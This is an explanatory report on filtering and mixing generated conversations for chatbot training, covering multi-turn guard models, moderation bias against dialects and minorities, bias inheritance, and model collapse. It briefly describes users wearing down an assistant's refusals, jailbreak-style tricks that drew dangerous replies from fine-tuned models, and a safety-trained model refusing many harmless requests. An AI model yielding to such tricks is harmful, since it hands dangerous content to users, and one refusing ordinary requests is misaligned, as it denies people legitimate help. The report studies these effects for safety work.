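A filter that looks at one turn at a time can approve every line of a harmful conversation. In a generated chat between partners, one might ask where the other is, then ask for a phone password, then ask for a promise to stop seeing a friend. Each request could be innocent by itself, but together they show controlling behaviour that a companion chatbot shouldn't learn. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of a message asking a child not to tell their mother about a chat. The request is harmless from an older sibling planning a surprise present but alarming from an adult stranger.

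*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes several ways harm can accumulate over a conversation. A user may gradually steer a routine conversation towards a forbidden subject, or wear down an assistant's refusals. An assistant may also reveal facts that are harmless individually but together identify a private person.

One test of guard models used 972 conversations, each with three user messages. In 750 of them, human testers had escalated towards something harmful, and the other 222 were ordinary chats. Given one conversation of each kind, the smallest version of Qwen3Guard gave the harmful one the higher score 99.7% of the time. The one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 did so 69.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both models read the whole conversation, so a classifier with access to the earlier turns may still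 use them poorly.

The near-perfect result may be inflated, because the harmful and ordinary chats came from different collections and a model could tell them apart partly by style. Mishra and colleagues found a worse flaw in an earlier test, where harmful conversations had three user messages and harmless ones had one, so counting the messages gave a perfect score.

To catch harm that builds up over several turns, a team can run the classifier on each reply together with all the earlier turns, then on the finished conversation. The extra checks create more false alarms. If a filter wrongly flagged 3% of harmless turns, and these errors were independent, it would flag 26% of harmless ten-turn conversations. The team should therefore measure the false-alarm rate for whole conversations.

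### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a team has generated 100,000 conversations and 2% of them are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones. The table compares this setting with a stricter one that catches 95% of the harmful conversations but wrongly flags 8% of the harmless ones.

| Setting | Harmful removed | Harmless removed | Harmful left |
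|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, 3% false alarms | 1,800 | 2,940 | 200 |
| Catches 95%, 8% false alarms | 1,900 | 7,840 | 100 |

Even at the first setting, most of the conversations the filter removes are harmless, because harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones. The stricter setting removes another 100 harmful conversations and another 4,900 harmless ones. That may be worthwhile when the team can generate replacements for a cent each, but it is much less so for human conversations, or for rare ones that the team worked hard to obtain.

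The example also shows why published F1 scores can be misleading. The first filter would score 93 on a test set in which half the conversations were harmful, but it scores 53 on these 100,000 conversations, even though its rates of misses and false alarms are the same.

The filter leaves 95,260 conversations, of which 200, or 0.21%, are harmful. The team cannot confirm this by reading a small random sample. If 300 conversations in a row turn out to be clean, the true rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of drawing 300 clean ones:

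(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A rate of 1% would mean about 950 harmful conversations in the remaining set. Readers would need to check about 3,000 conversations and find none harmful to rule out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence.

Random reading is even less useful for rare categories. Markov and colleagues found that only 0.04% of the prompts they sampled from OpenAI's users involved self-harm, so a random 10,000 would include about four. They therefore chose a mix of texts for labelling: random ones, ones with high scores from the current classifier, and ones with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. They found up to 22 times as many harmful examples this way as with random selection. To check the labels, they regularly read ten texts per category that people had marked as harmful and ten that the classifier had scored as likely to be harmful.

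A chatbot team can do the same with its filter's output. Reading conversations that scored just below the threshold is the quickest way to find harmful ones the filter missed, and reading the removed conversations shows which were harmless. The team still needs the random sample, because only that gives an estimate for the whole dataset. Reading won't reveal traits that a student picks up from harmless-looking text, so the team also has to test the student for them.

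### Whose conversations the filter removes

False alarms affect some groups more than others. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as other tweets to be labelled offensive by classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets. The bias came partly from the annotators, who were less likely to call a tweet offensive when researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

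*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) showed that such errors can carry over into text generation. Methods for making language models less toxic also made them worse at handling African American English and text that mentioned minority groups. A dialogue team runs the same risk if its filter removes text written in a dialect along with the abuse.

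More recent audits show that classifiers still have trouble with text about minorities. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services during 2024. The services often treated words for a group, such as "black", as signs of hate. They wrongly flagged people arguing against hate or reclaiming a slur, as well as harmless text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. In one test with 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385, including at least 185 of the harmless ones.

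The services also differed widely in how they balanced false alarms against missed hate. On a set of long online comments, Google's wrongly flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones and missed 1.8% of the hateful ones, while Amazon's had error rates of about 8% on both. Perspective, which was used to measure toxicity in Synthetic-Persona-Chat, missed 75.4% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, which are model-written and mostly indirect. A low Perspective score is therefore poor evidence that generated dialogue contains no subtle hate. The services may have changed since 2024, and Hartmann and colleagues did not test them on dialect.

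Newer guard models have similar faults. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages with the same kinds of difficult statements they had used to test the word list. The table gives the results for two languages.

| System | English: harmless flagged | English: hate missed | Arabic: harmless flagged | Arabic: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 4.3% | 100% |
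| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 43.9% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion) | 41.3% | 15.0% | 43.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 26.2% | 8.6% | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| PolyGuard (7 billion) | 60.7% | 0.7% | 69.0% | 15.9% |

The larger Qwen3Guard is clearly better than the smaller one in English, but in Arabic it misses more hate. The word list has the lowest rate of false alarms in Arabic because it flags almost nothing. It gives Arabic speakers no protection against this kind of hate, but a team that checked only false alarms might conclude that it treats them best.

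These rates are far higher than a team should expect on ordinary conversations, since the harmless statements were chosen to look like hate. The guard models were also designed for a different purpose, which was to judge requests to chatbots under a broad safety policy. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells moderation technology, but the test statements are public, so others can repeat the work. People also disagree about some of the statements, and native French speakers had marked 55% of the harmless French ones as hateful.

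A filter that wrongly flags conversations about some groups more often than others can reduce those groups' share of the training data, and the overall false-alarm rate won't show it. Suppose that 9,800 of the 98,000 harmless conversations in the earlier example, or 10%, are about a minority group. If the filter wrongly flags 20% of those and only 1.1% of the others, it still removes about 2,940 conversations, an overall false-alarm rate of 3%. But the group's share of the remaining harmless conversations falls from 10% to 8.2%, and the conversations removed are likely to be the ones in which people discuss prejudice or use their own dialect.

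To find out whether a filter works worse for some groups, a team has to calculate the rates of false alarms and misses separately for each group, using enough examples of each. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a filter with a 10% error rate for each of ten groups. With 100 examples per group, chance alone produced an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst results. They recommend about 200 examples per group to detect a group for which the filter does 10 points worse, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference.

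Raising the classifier's threshold for one dialect reduces false alarms but also lets through more abuse aimed at the people who speak it. It is better to send flagged conversations that mention a group or use a dialect to a model that reads the content policy, and then to reviewers who know the dialect. If false alarms remain common, the team can label some of them as harmless and retrain the classifier on them.

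### Deleting, rewriting or labelling

The simplest way to handle a harmful conversation is to delete it. For some material, such as sexual content involving minors, deletion is the only acceptable response. But a guard model can flag a conversation because of what the user asked, even if the assistant answered well, and deleting it would remove a good example from the student model's training data.

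The Qwen Team trained a small chat model with safety as the only goal. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and receives a reward for good ones, and Qwen3Guard classified which replies were safe. After training, the model refused 96.6% of the test requests, up from 12.9%. The test had 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones, so if the figure covers all of them, the model must have refused at least 135 of the harmless ones.

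The Qwen Team then also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%, while another guard model still judged 98.1% of the replies safe. This is only indirect evidence about filtering, because the team used reinforcement learning rather than removing training data. But it shows that a model can respond safely to most dangerous requests without a flat refusal, and a student model could learn this from well-answered conversations.

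Rewriting keeps the difficult request and replaces the bad answer with one that follows the written policy and passes the same filters. For a social chatbot, which may learn from both speakers, the team should also exclude the abusive speaker's lines from the text the student model learns to produce. One risk is that a model rewriting an insult will also turn the speaker's dialect into standard English.

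Labelling keeps harmful text in the training data but marks it as harmful. In preference training, a harmful reply can serve as the worse one in a pair. A team can also put a tag in front of harmful text during training, then prompt the finished model to produce the untagged kind. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested such tags. The tagged models wrote far less undesirable text than ordinary ones, and the method balanced safety and ability better than the alternatives, including filtering the data.

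There is also some evidence for leaving toxic text in. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues pretrained small models with different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The models trained on some of this text were more toxic at first, but the researchers could then suppress the toxicity more effectively, apparently because the models had formed a clearer internal representation of it. Both studies concern pretraining on general text, which is different from fine-tuning on a few thousand generated conversations. A team that leaves unlabeled harmful replies in such a fine-tuning set trains the student model to write them.

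For most teams, it makes sense to delete illegal material and conversations with no training value, rewrite harmful replies to realistic requests, and keep good replies to harmful requests. Labelling is worth the extra work mainly for teams that already do preference training.

### Training filters on generated text

Because harmful text is rare in ordinary logs, developers also generate it to train their filters. Markov and colleagues used templates to have GPT-3 write examples of rare categories. In one template, they requested a forum post about self-harm, specified the narrator and the writing level, and required a random word such as "camera". They also banned the phrase "self-harm" because it would have made the post too easy to recognise.

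The researchers also used generated text to correct a bias. An early version of their classifier labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. They created 69,000 examples from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", labelling a sentence hateful if the subject was a group of people and harmless if the subject was an object such as a "black blanket". Adding these examples raised the classifier's score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The score summarises how well a classifier finds harmful text without false alarms across all thresholds, with 1 being perfect. The researchers think the contrast trained the classifier not to treat a group's name or a negative word as hateful by itself.

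Adding twice as much generated text as there was human-labelled data made the classifier worse when each generated text was labelled according to what the prompt had asked for. Some of those labels were presumably wrong, since a model asked for hateful text may write something harmless.

Later studies also have mixed results. Hui, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ToxiLab*, found that open models prompted for harmful text often refused or wrote blunt, repetitive examples. They fine-tuned one of them, Mistral, on real harmful text and used its output to train a small classifier. The classifier's F1 score rose from 0.534 to 0.835 for sexual content, but only from 0.608 to 0.672 for hate. For self-harm it fell from 0.560 to 0.541, though adding examples from GPT-4 raised it to 0.788.

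The earlier *ToxiCraft* (Hui, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to expand a few real examples while randomly varying the tone, swearing, irony, country and year. GPT-4 also wrote text to go before and after a short post, since context can help a classifier recognise harm. Hui, Guo and colleagues report that classifiers trained on the generated data perform nearly as well as, or better than, those trained on human-labelled data. The method adds the best generated examples to the seeds, creating the same kind of feedback loop as ConvoGen.

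In *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs*, Pletenev, Panchenko and Moskovskiy (2025) used altered versions of Llama 3 and Qwen to write toxic counterparts of neutral sentences, then trained models on the pairs to rewrite toxic text politely. These models did up to 30% worse than models trained on human data because the generators kept using the same small set of insults. The study didn't train filters, but a filter that had seen only those insults would probably miss many others.

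This weakness matters more when filtering the human part of the dataset, where people are more inventive, than when filtering generated conversations, which may contain the same few insults. A team that trains one filter for both should include human-written harmful text in the training data and test the filter separately on each.

Generated text can also help a filter handle new formats. Pham and colleagues took 1,000 existing safety examples and had a model rewrite them as conversations and as logs of software agents. After they trained the smallest Qwen3Guard on all the versions, its F1 score rose by an average of 45 points on three tests with unfamiliar formats or policies, and hardly changed on ordinary messages. None of the three tests used everyday chats, so a dialogue team would have to check whether the gain carries over. The team should also store the harmful examples separately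 from the chatbot's training data so that nobody adds them by mistake.

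## How much generated data to mix in

After filtering, a team has to choose the generated share, the fraction of all items in the training set that are generated. Counting items can understate the generator's influence, because models tend to write more than people do. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025), models' answers were about three times as long as people's answers to the same questions. At that ratio, the generator writes about a quarter of the words when the generated share is 10%, and three-quarters when it is 50%. A student normally learns from every word of a reply, so the team should record the share of words as well.

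Researchers have varied the share of generated data in two ways. Some keep the training set the same size and replace human examples with generated ones. Others keep all the human examples and add generated ones, as in augmentation. Most of the evidence comes from replacement experiments, where a worse result may be due to the generated text or to the loss of human examples.

### Quality at different shares

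No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied the share of generated data while training a chatbot. One of the closest, *Transition-Matrix Regularization for Next Dialogue Act Prediction in Counselling Conversations* (2026), studies classifiers that predict what a speaker will do next, such as ask a question. It compares only two shares, 0 and 81%, and finds no consistent benefit from the generated examples. With them, the F1 score of one large pretrained classifier fell from 0.292 to 0.281, but a simple neural network's rose from 0.097 to 0.234. The generated text seems to have helped mainly when the model had little other data to learn from.

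Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, tested a wider range of mixtures by replacing human training examples with generated ones. They used eight datasets of questions or factual claims, each paired with a passage of text as evidence. GPT-3.5 wrote a new question and answer, or a new claim, for each passage, and the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each mixture. On almost all the datasets, performance fell only slightly until the generated share reached 90%, then dropped sharply.

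Two of the datasets have some connection with dialogue. CoQA contains series of questions about a passage, though Ashok and May used only the first question in each series. QAConv contains questions about emails, panel discussions and workplace chats. The scores below, out of 100, measure how closely the wording of the student's answers matches that of human answers.

| Generated share | CoQA | QAConv |
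|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.9 | 35.1 |
| 25% | 44.1 | 33.5 |
| 50% | 38.7 | 33.1 |
| 75% | 46.4 | 34.2 |
| 90% | 44.5 | 34.8 |
| 100% | 18.2 | 30.2 |

The final drop is large for CoQA and modest for QAConv. The other rows are too uneven to identify a best share, since the CoQA score is lower at 50% than at 90%.

In training sets of 5,000 examples, including just 125 human ones reliably improved the student. Ashok and May also estimated, for four datasets, how many extra generated examples would match the benefit of 200 human ones. At the prices quoted earlier, $1.30 for a human example and a cent for a generated one, the 200 human examples would cost $260.

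| Task | Generated examples needed (median) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checking claims against Wikipedia | 237 | $2 |
| Applying a passage to a new situation | 6,006 | $60 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 16,905 | $169 |
| Answering questions about children's stories | 36,901 | $369 |

Generated examples are still cheaper for three of the four tasks. But the saving for sentence pairs is only about a third, even though each generated example costs less than a hundredth as much as a human one. Ashok and May warn against taking the largest estimates literally.

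The human examples in these tests came from the same datasets as the test questions. When Ashok and May tested student models on a dataset outside their training data, performance declined steadily as the share of generated data rose, and the last few human examples made no special difference. A small human set is therefore most useful when it resembles the conversations the chatbot will have.

Generated text can also help when human examples are scarce. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that performance on question answering and story completion generally fell as the generated share rose. However, moderately varied generated text could improve performance if there were few human examples and the generated ones closely resembled them. Highly varied generated text made performance worse.

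*When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have* (2026) describes a speech recognition experiment in which researchers held the human data fixed at one hour and added between 1 and 54 hours of generated speech. In a further run, they used five hours of human speech.

| Human speech | Generated speech | Generated share | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% | 24.6% |
| 1 hour | 5 hours | 83% | 24.2% |
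| 1 hour | 25 hours | 96% | 16.8% |
| 1 hour | 54 hours | 98% | 20.3% |
| 5 hours | 25 hours | 83% | 14.6% |

Errors fell until the developers had added 25 hours of generated speech, then rose again. Generated speech makes up 83% of two of the mixtures, but their error rates are very different because one has five times as much human and generated speech as the other. The percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the hours of each.

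Studies in other fields recommend quite different shares of generated data, and none of their figures is a safe default for a chatbot. For pretraining on general text, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports a best share of about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25% for one with 6 billion. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) gives 30% for a small model. In *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation* (2026), 30% also did better than 50% or 70% for recognising air-traffic radio speech, but the training schedule changed how often real recordings appeared in training, so the share may not be the cause.

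### Bias at different shares

A share of generated data that is good for quality can still increase bias. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, measured bias at shares of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50%. They had the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 write the generated text, then fine-tuned the same model on it.

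The gender bias experiment trained the student to name the profession of the person described in a short biography. The people were architects, dentists, nurses, painters, professors and software engineers. The human data was 3,600 real biographies from the web, half about men and half about women. The total stayed at 3,600 when generated biographies were mixed in, so a 50% generated share left 1,800 real ones.

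The researchers wrote six kinds of prompt to induce bias. Three asked for a biography of one person and gave the person's gender, only a name, or a combination of age, gender and culture. The other three described two colleagues in one of these ways and asked for a biography of "the outstanding one", so the model had to choose between them. A seventh, neutral prompt gave no personal details and asked for a biography of, for example, a dentist.

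They then gave the student three tests. It named the professions of 1,800 people whose biographies were not in the training data. It recommended salaries for 60 biographies per profession, half of them about men. The third was a hiring test, in which it chose among eight equally qualified candidates known only by name, a man and a woman from each of four cultures (Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish). The researchers repeated this test 60 times per profession.

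The student became more accurate on men's biographies and less accurate on women's with every kind of prompt and at every share of generated data. Recommended salaries rose for both, but more for men, except when the generated biographies came from prompts that compared two names. In the hiring test, Spanish men gained more than Spanish women, especially at shares of 5% and 10%, while results for Arabic candidates of both genders worsened in nearly every case. Li and colleagues published the main results as graphs, which show the direction of the changes more clearly than their size.

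The loss of real biographies could explain a fall in accuracy, but not why accuracy fell for women and rose for men, so the generated text probably had its own effect. A team that looked only at overall accuracy could miss this effect, because a four-point gain for men and a four-point loss for women would cancel out.

The neutral prompt is the closest to what a developer would normally write, and it produced the largest disparities in hiring. Llama's neutral biographies were mostly about women in five of the six professions, including professor and software engineer, yet accuracy on women's biographies fell. Auditors who only count who appears in the generated text can therefore miss how a student model will treat those people, and may conclude that the wrong group is at risk.

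Li and colleagues also studied cultural bias. The training data was 2,833 answers to survey questions on subjects such as religion and politics, and the model wrote its share of them in the role of someone from one of the four cultures. They then tested the student on detecting various kinds of unwanted text. When 10% or 20% of the answers were generated, the student generally got better at tasks only loosely tied to bias, such as detecting spam and hate speech. It got worse at tasks directly about prejudice, such as detecting homophobia and misogyny, even with small shares of generated answers, and the decline continued as the share rose. A general hate-speech test would not have revealed this decline.

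In a separate test, the student wrote stories about characters with names from each culture. The proportion of negative adjectives fell for Spanish characters at every share of generated data, but rose for Arabic characters at 20% and 50%.

The researchers then repeated the gender experiment over several rounds, using the neutral prompt. In each round, half the data was generated and the other half was fresh human biographies. Recommended salaries for men kept rising, while those for women began to fall. Arabic candidates did steadily worse in the hiring test. Accuracy eventually fell for men too, so their first-round advantage did not last. The fresh human biographies were not enough to stop the bias from growing.

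### When the bias runs the other way

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They started with 89,600 human biographies from seven professions, again balanced by gender, and replaced half with generated ones. This time recommended salaries rose for women and fell for men, and the student chose fewer men with every kind of prompt in the hiring test.

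They suggest that OpenAI's training to make the model fair and inclusive had made it favour historically underrepresented groups, and that the generated biographies strengthened this tendency. They did not test this explanation, and the larger dataset may also have contributed. But the direction also varied among other models, with Qwen3 models widening the gap in men's favour, as Llama had, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model reversing it.

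A team therefore cannot assume that its generator will reproduce the familiar stereotype. A team that tests only for bias against women will miss bias against men. The direction of the bias may also change with a new generator, even if the prompts and the share of generated data stay the same.

### Three remedies

Li and colleagues tried three ways of keeping generated text in the training set while reducing the bias that the student learns from it.

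The simplest option is to start each generated text with a warning that it may contain bias. Korbak and colleagues tested similar tags for undesirable text in pretraining.

The second is masking. The researchers replaced names and words for cultures with the placeholder "[MASK]", and changed "he" and "she" to "they".

The third adds a term to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. It depends on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each text inside the model. The added term is

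*L* = (mean of φ(*x*, *y*) over human examples − mean of φ(*x*, *y*) over generated examples)²,

where *x* is a question, *y* is its answer and φ(*x*, *y*) is the embedding of the pair. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers and the means were (0.2, 0.5) for human text and (0.5, 0.1) for generated text, the term would be 0.3² + 0.4², or 0.25. Reducing it brings the two averages closer together.

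| Remedy | Where it worked best | Where it did little |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Naming professions, recommending salaries | Hiring at shares above 5%, most cultural tasks |
| Masking | Shares of 5%, prompts that openly compared groups | Higher shares, biases not tied to particular words |
| Matching averages | Recommending salaries, hiring at shares up to 20% | Cultural answers that already had similar embeddings |

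No remedy worked everywhere. At a 5% share, the warning could increase the bias from prompts that compared a man with a woman, perhaps because it drew attention to the contrast. With GPT-4o-mini, which now put men at a disadvantage, masking raised men's salaries and share of jobs but did not close the gap.

Another weakness of matching averages is that two sets of texts can have the same average even if one is much more varied than the other. For example, one number in the embedding might measure how traditional a grandmother sounds, from 0 to 1. If half the grandmothers in the human-written texts score 0 and half score 1, their average is 0.5. A generated set in which every grandmother scores 0.5 would have the same average, even though its grandmothers all sound equally traditional.

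The remedies would also need changes for dialogue. Masking can make a conversation hard to follow when two speakers discuss their families, and a social chatbot might learn to write the placeholder in its replies. The warning is easy to try, but Li and colleagues tested it on biographies and survey answers, not on conversations. They conclude that changes during fine-tuning are not enough for subtle biases, so developers also need to take care when generating the data.

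### One generator or several

A team can also keep the share of generated data the same but draw it from several models. Schaffelder and Gatt tested this with about 15,000 general questions from Dolly, a dataset with human-written answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters on the human answers, on answers from one Llama model, or on answers from four models of different families, including Llama. The models that generated the answers came in three sizes.

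They measured how varied the students' answers were using perplexity, which is low when a model can predict a text well. They also had each student choose the better of two news summaries, to test whether it preferred summaries by its own original model. Such a preference matters when a model chooses which conversations to keep. The table gives results for the smaller student and small generators, with a preference of 0 meaning no favouritism.

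| Source of the training answers | Perplexity of the student's answers | Preference for its own model's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.30 | 0.258 |
| One model | 1.26 | 0.193 |
| Four models | 1.38 | 0.159 |
| People | 2.68 | −0.013 |

Training on one model's answers made the student's writing more predictable than before, while training on four models' answers made it less predictable. The student trained on four models' answers was also better at predicting human text. These gains are small compared with the effect of human answers. The larger student still strongly preferred model-written summaries to human ones, and using four models did little to reduce that preference.

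The safety results are less encouraging. The researchers sent the student models harmful requests, many with tricks to get around a model's safeguards, and another model rated the replies for harmfulness and quality. They were most concerned about replies that scored highly on both, since a clear answer to a dangerous question is more usable than a muddled one. When requests included these tricks, 39.4% of the smaller models' replies scored highly on both. The student trained on one small model's answers gave 36.3% of these dangerous replies, although it was only one of four models compared.

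Using several generators did not always make the student safer, and the 70-billion-parameter student gave more dangerous replies when trained on answers from several large generators. Schaffelder and Gatt suspect that large models handle risky requests differently from one another, so a mixture gives the student conflicting examples. The model that rated the replies was itself a Llama model, and people did not check its ratings, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

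The training questions in this study were ordinary ones about facts, writing and similar tasks, so filtering out every harmful answer would not have prevented the problem. Training on the human answers also weakened the student's safeguards, though the resulting harmful replies were often poor. A team should repeat its safety tests after any fine-tuning, whatever the source of the data.

Schaffelder and Gatt used single questions and answers, whereas Gedeon and Mihajlik (2026) used whole conversations in *Efficient ASR Training with Conversations that Never Happened*. Five models wrote the conversations in Hungarian, and a text-to-speech program read them aloud to train a speech recogniser. The generated conversations improved recognition, but using more models to write them did not reliably help when the researchers kept the total at 500 conversations. This comparison was not quite even,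 because the models wrote conversations of different lengths and the amount of speech therefore varied.

Neither study measured whether using several generators reduces bias against groups of people. Mixing their output averages a simple skew. If four generators portray 85%, 88%, 90% and 93% of nurses as women, an equal mixture has 89%, still far above the 70% in the human conversations in the earlier example. Mixing would help more if the generators had opposite biases, as Llama and GPT-4o-mini did in the hiring test. But the team would have to measure each generator's bias first, and a mixture that is balanced on average could still contain two sets of stereotypes.

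### Finding the right share

Since no published figure applies to every chatbot, a team has to test several shares on its own data:

1. Set aside human conversations for testing, with enough from each group that the chatbot will serve.
2. Keep all the remaining human conversations in every training set.
3. Generate and filter the largest batch needed, then take random subsets of it for the smaller shares.
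4. Train a student at each of three or four shares, including 0%.
5. Repeat each training run with at least three random seeds, the numbers that determine details such as the order of examples.
6. Plot overall quality and the gaps between groups on separate graphs.

With *H* human conversations, the number of generated ones needed for a share *g* is

*gH* / (1 − *g*).

For generated conversations to make up 10% of a dataset with 10,000 human ones, about 1,111 must be added. A 30% share takes about 4,286, and a 50% share takes 10,000. The number needed rises steeply after that, reaching 90,000 for a 90% share.

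Adding conversations also makes training longer, which can improve a student by itself. To separate the two effects, the team can train another student on the human conversations alone, repeating them until training lasts as long as it did at the 50% share. If this student does just as well, the generated conversations have added nothing useful.

The team should repeat the comparison because a single run can exaggerate a difference. In the air-traffic study, two models differed by 4.21 percentage points in a single run but by an average of 0.875 points in later, more standardised runs. In two pairs of the later runs, the models ranked in the opposite order. The team should also run the comparison on a model of the size it plans to release, because the best share of generated data in pretraining was higher for the larger model.

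Teams with several kinds of generated data can use the procedure in *BAP v2* (2025), a project on following instructions in Minecraft conversations. The project first trained on each of three synthetic datasets separately to find the point where more examples stopped helping. It then tried combinations of amounts near those points, together with the human data, and chose the one that scored best on the human task.

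The two graphs may favour different shares. Consider a chatbot for which 10% of users write in a dialect, with these invented results:

| Generated share | Good replies, overall | Good replies, standard English | Good replies, dialect | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.6% | 70% | 66% | 4 |
| 10% | 74.6% | 75% | 71% | 4 |
| 30% | 79.2% | 80% | 72% | 8 |
| 50% | 81.6% | 83% | 69% | 14 |

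Overall quality is highest with 50% generated data, but dialect users get worse replies at that share than at 10% or 30%. Choosing between 10% and 30% is harder, because dialect users do slightly better at 30% but the gap between them and other users doubles. A team that had set a five-point limit on that gap would choose 10%. It could then find and add what the generated conversations lack, such as users who write in the dialect, and try 30% again.

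## Training on several generations of model output

A team that has trained a chatbot on generated conversations may then use it to write the training conversations for the next version, which puts the chatbot's biases and habits back into the training data. A round, which many researchers call a generation, is one cycle of generating data with a model and training the next model on it.

A team can also start such a loop by accident. It may label its own chatbot's logs as human data, even though the chatbot wrote half the turns, or scrape a forum where people post text that a chatbot helped them write. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes the same problem with photographs. Some people post pictures online that a program has tagged, and the developers of the program's next version collect the tags as if people had written them. Google researchers began to watermark their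 translation system's output because they worried that the system would learn from its own translations on the web.

Successive generations of models can also come from different companies. The developers of Olmo 3, for example, trained it on answers from DeepSeek R1. According to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), few researchers have studied the long-term effects of models training on each other's output. Most experiments cover one model and its successors.

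### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes two stages of model collapse. In the early stage, a model loses information about rare cases. In the late stage, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and is often far less varied.

The main cause is that every dataset is finite. Suppose one conversation in 20,000 has a speaker who uses a hearing aid, and a generator that copies this rate perfectly writes 10,000 conversations. The chance that none of them has such a speaker is

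(1 − 1/20,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

If the generated conversations leave out a rare kind of speaker, a model trained only on them has no examples of that speaker to copy, and neither do its successors, so rare content lost in any round does not come back. Shumailov and colleagues add two lesser causes: a model may be too simple to represent the data, and the training procedure may not find the best fit.

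They point out that rare events often matter to marginalised groups, so losing those events makes a model less fair. In Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea*, the AI researcher Leqi Liu says, for example, that minority groups' ways of expressing themselves would appear less and less often.

To test this on a language model, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's small OPT-125m model on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 after each block, which produced a dataset as large as the original. They then trained the next model on that dataset, and continued this way for nine rounds. The model trained on real text had a perplexity of 34 on real articles (lower is better), and training on generated text made the scores 20 to 28 points worse. By the ninth round, the model responded to a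 prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

In a second version, the researchers put a random 10% of the original human text into every round, and the models got only slightly worse. These models also trained for twice as many passes over the data, so the human text may not be the only reason the decline was small.

Collapse can be slow. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that, in simple statistical models, a word survives for a number of rounds roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. By that rule, a feature found in 50 conversations would last about ten times as long as one found in 5. Shumailov told Science News that large companies check their data for drift and would notice a problem early, but that people building smaller models are more exposed. Those people include teams fine-tuning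 a chatbot on a few thousand conversations.

Repeatedly training a model can damage it even if humans wrote all the data. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, separated this effect from that of training on model output. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 5,000 medical questions, each with a research passage to base the answer on. In one condition, each model after the first trained on its predecessor's answers, while in the other, every model trained on the original human answers again.

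After three further rounds, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on generated answers wrote 60 words per answer, up from 42. The share of diseases and chemicals in its answers that also appeared in the passage fell by 24 percentage points. When the model was trained on human answers, the length fell from 43 words to 38 and the share rose by 9 points. Length and share changed in the same directions in both runs and for a smaller model. A chatbot team might miss the decline on a quick reading, because the answers became longer but no more repetitive. But the researchers replaced every human answer, which a team adding generated conversations to human data would not do.

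### Replacing human data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that earlier experimenters saw collapse largely because they discarded the old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model generated a new collection of the same size, and the team trained a fresh model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far, including the originals.

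The models became steadily worse at predicting the original kind of story when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed as good as the first model or improved when the stories accumulated. Accumulation also gives later models more training text, so the researchers ran a third version in which the generated stories replaced the originals but the dataset grew at the same rate. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories helped beyond the effect of having more text.

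GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories. The experiment is good evidence for keeping the starting data, but that data lacked much of the variety of human conversation.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If each round adds random noise and *c* is the error after the first round, the expected error after *n* rounds is

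replacing: *cn*

accumulating: *c*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²), which is always below 1.65*c*.

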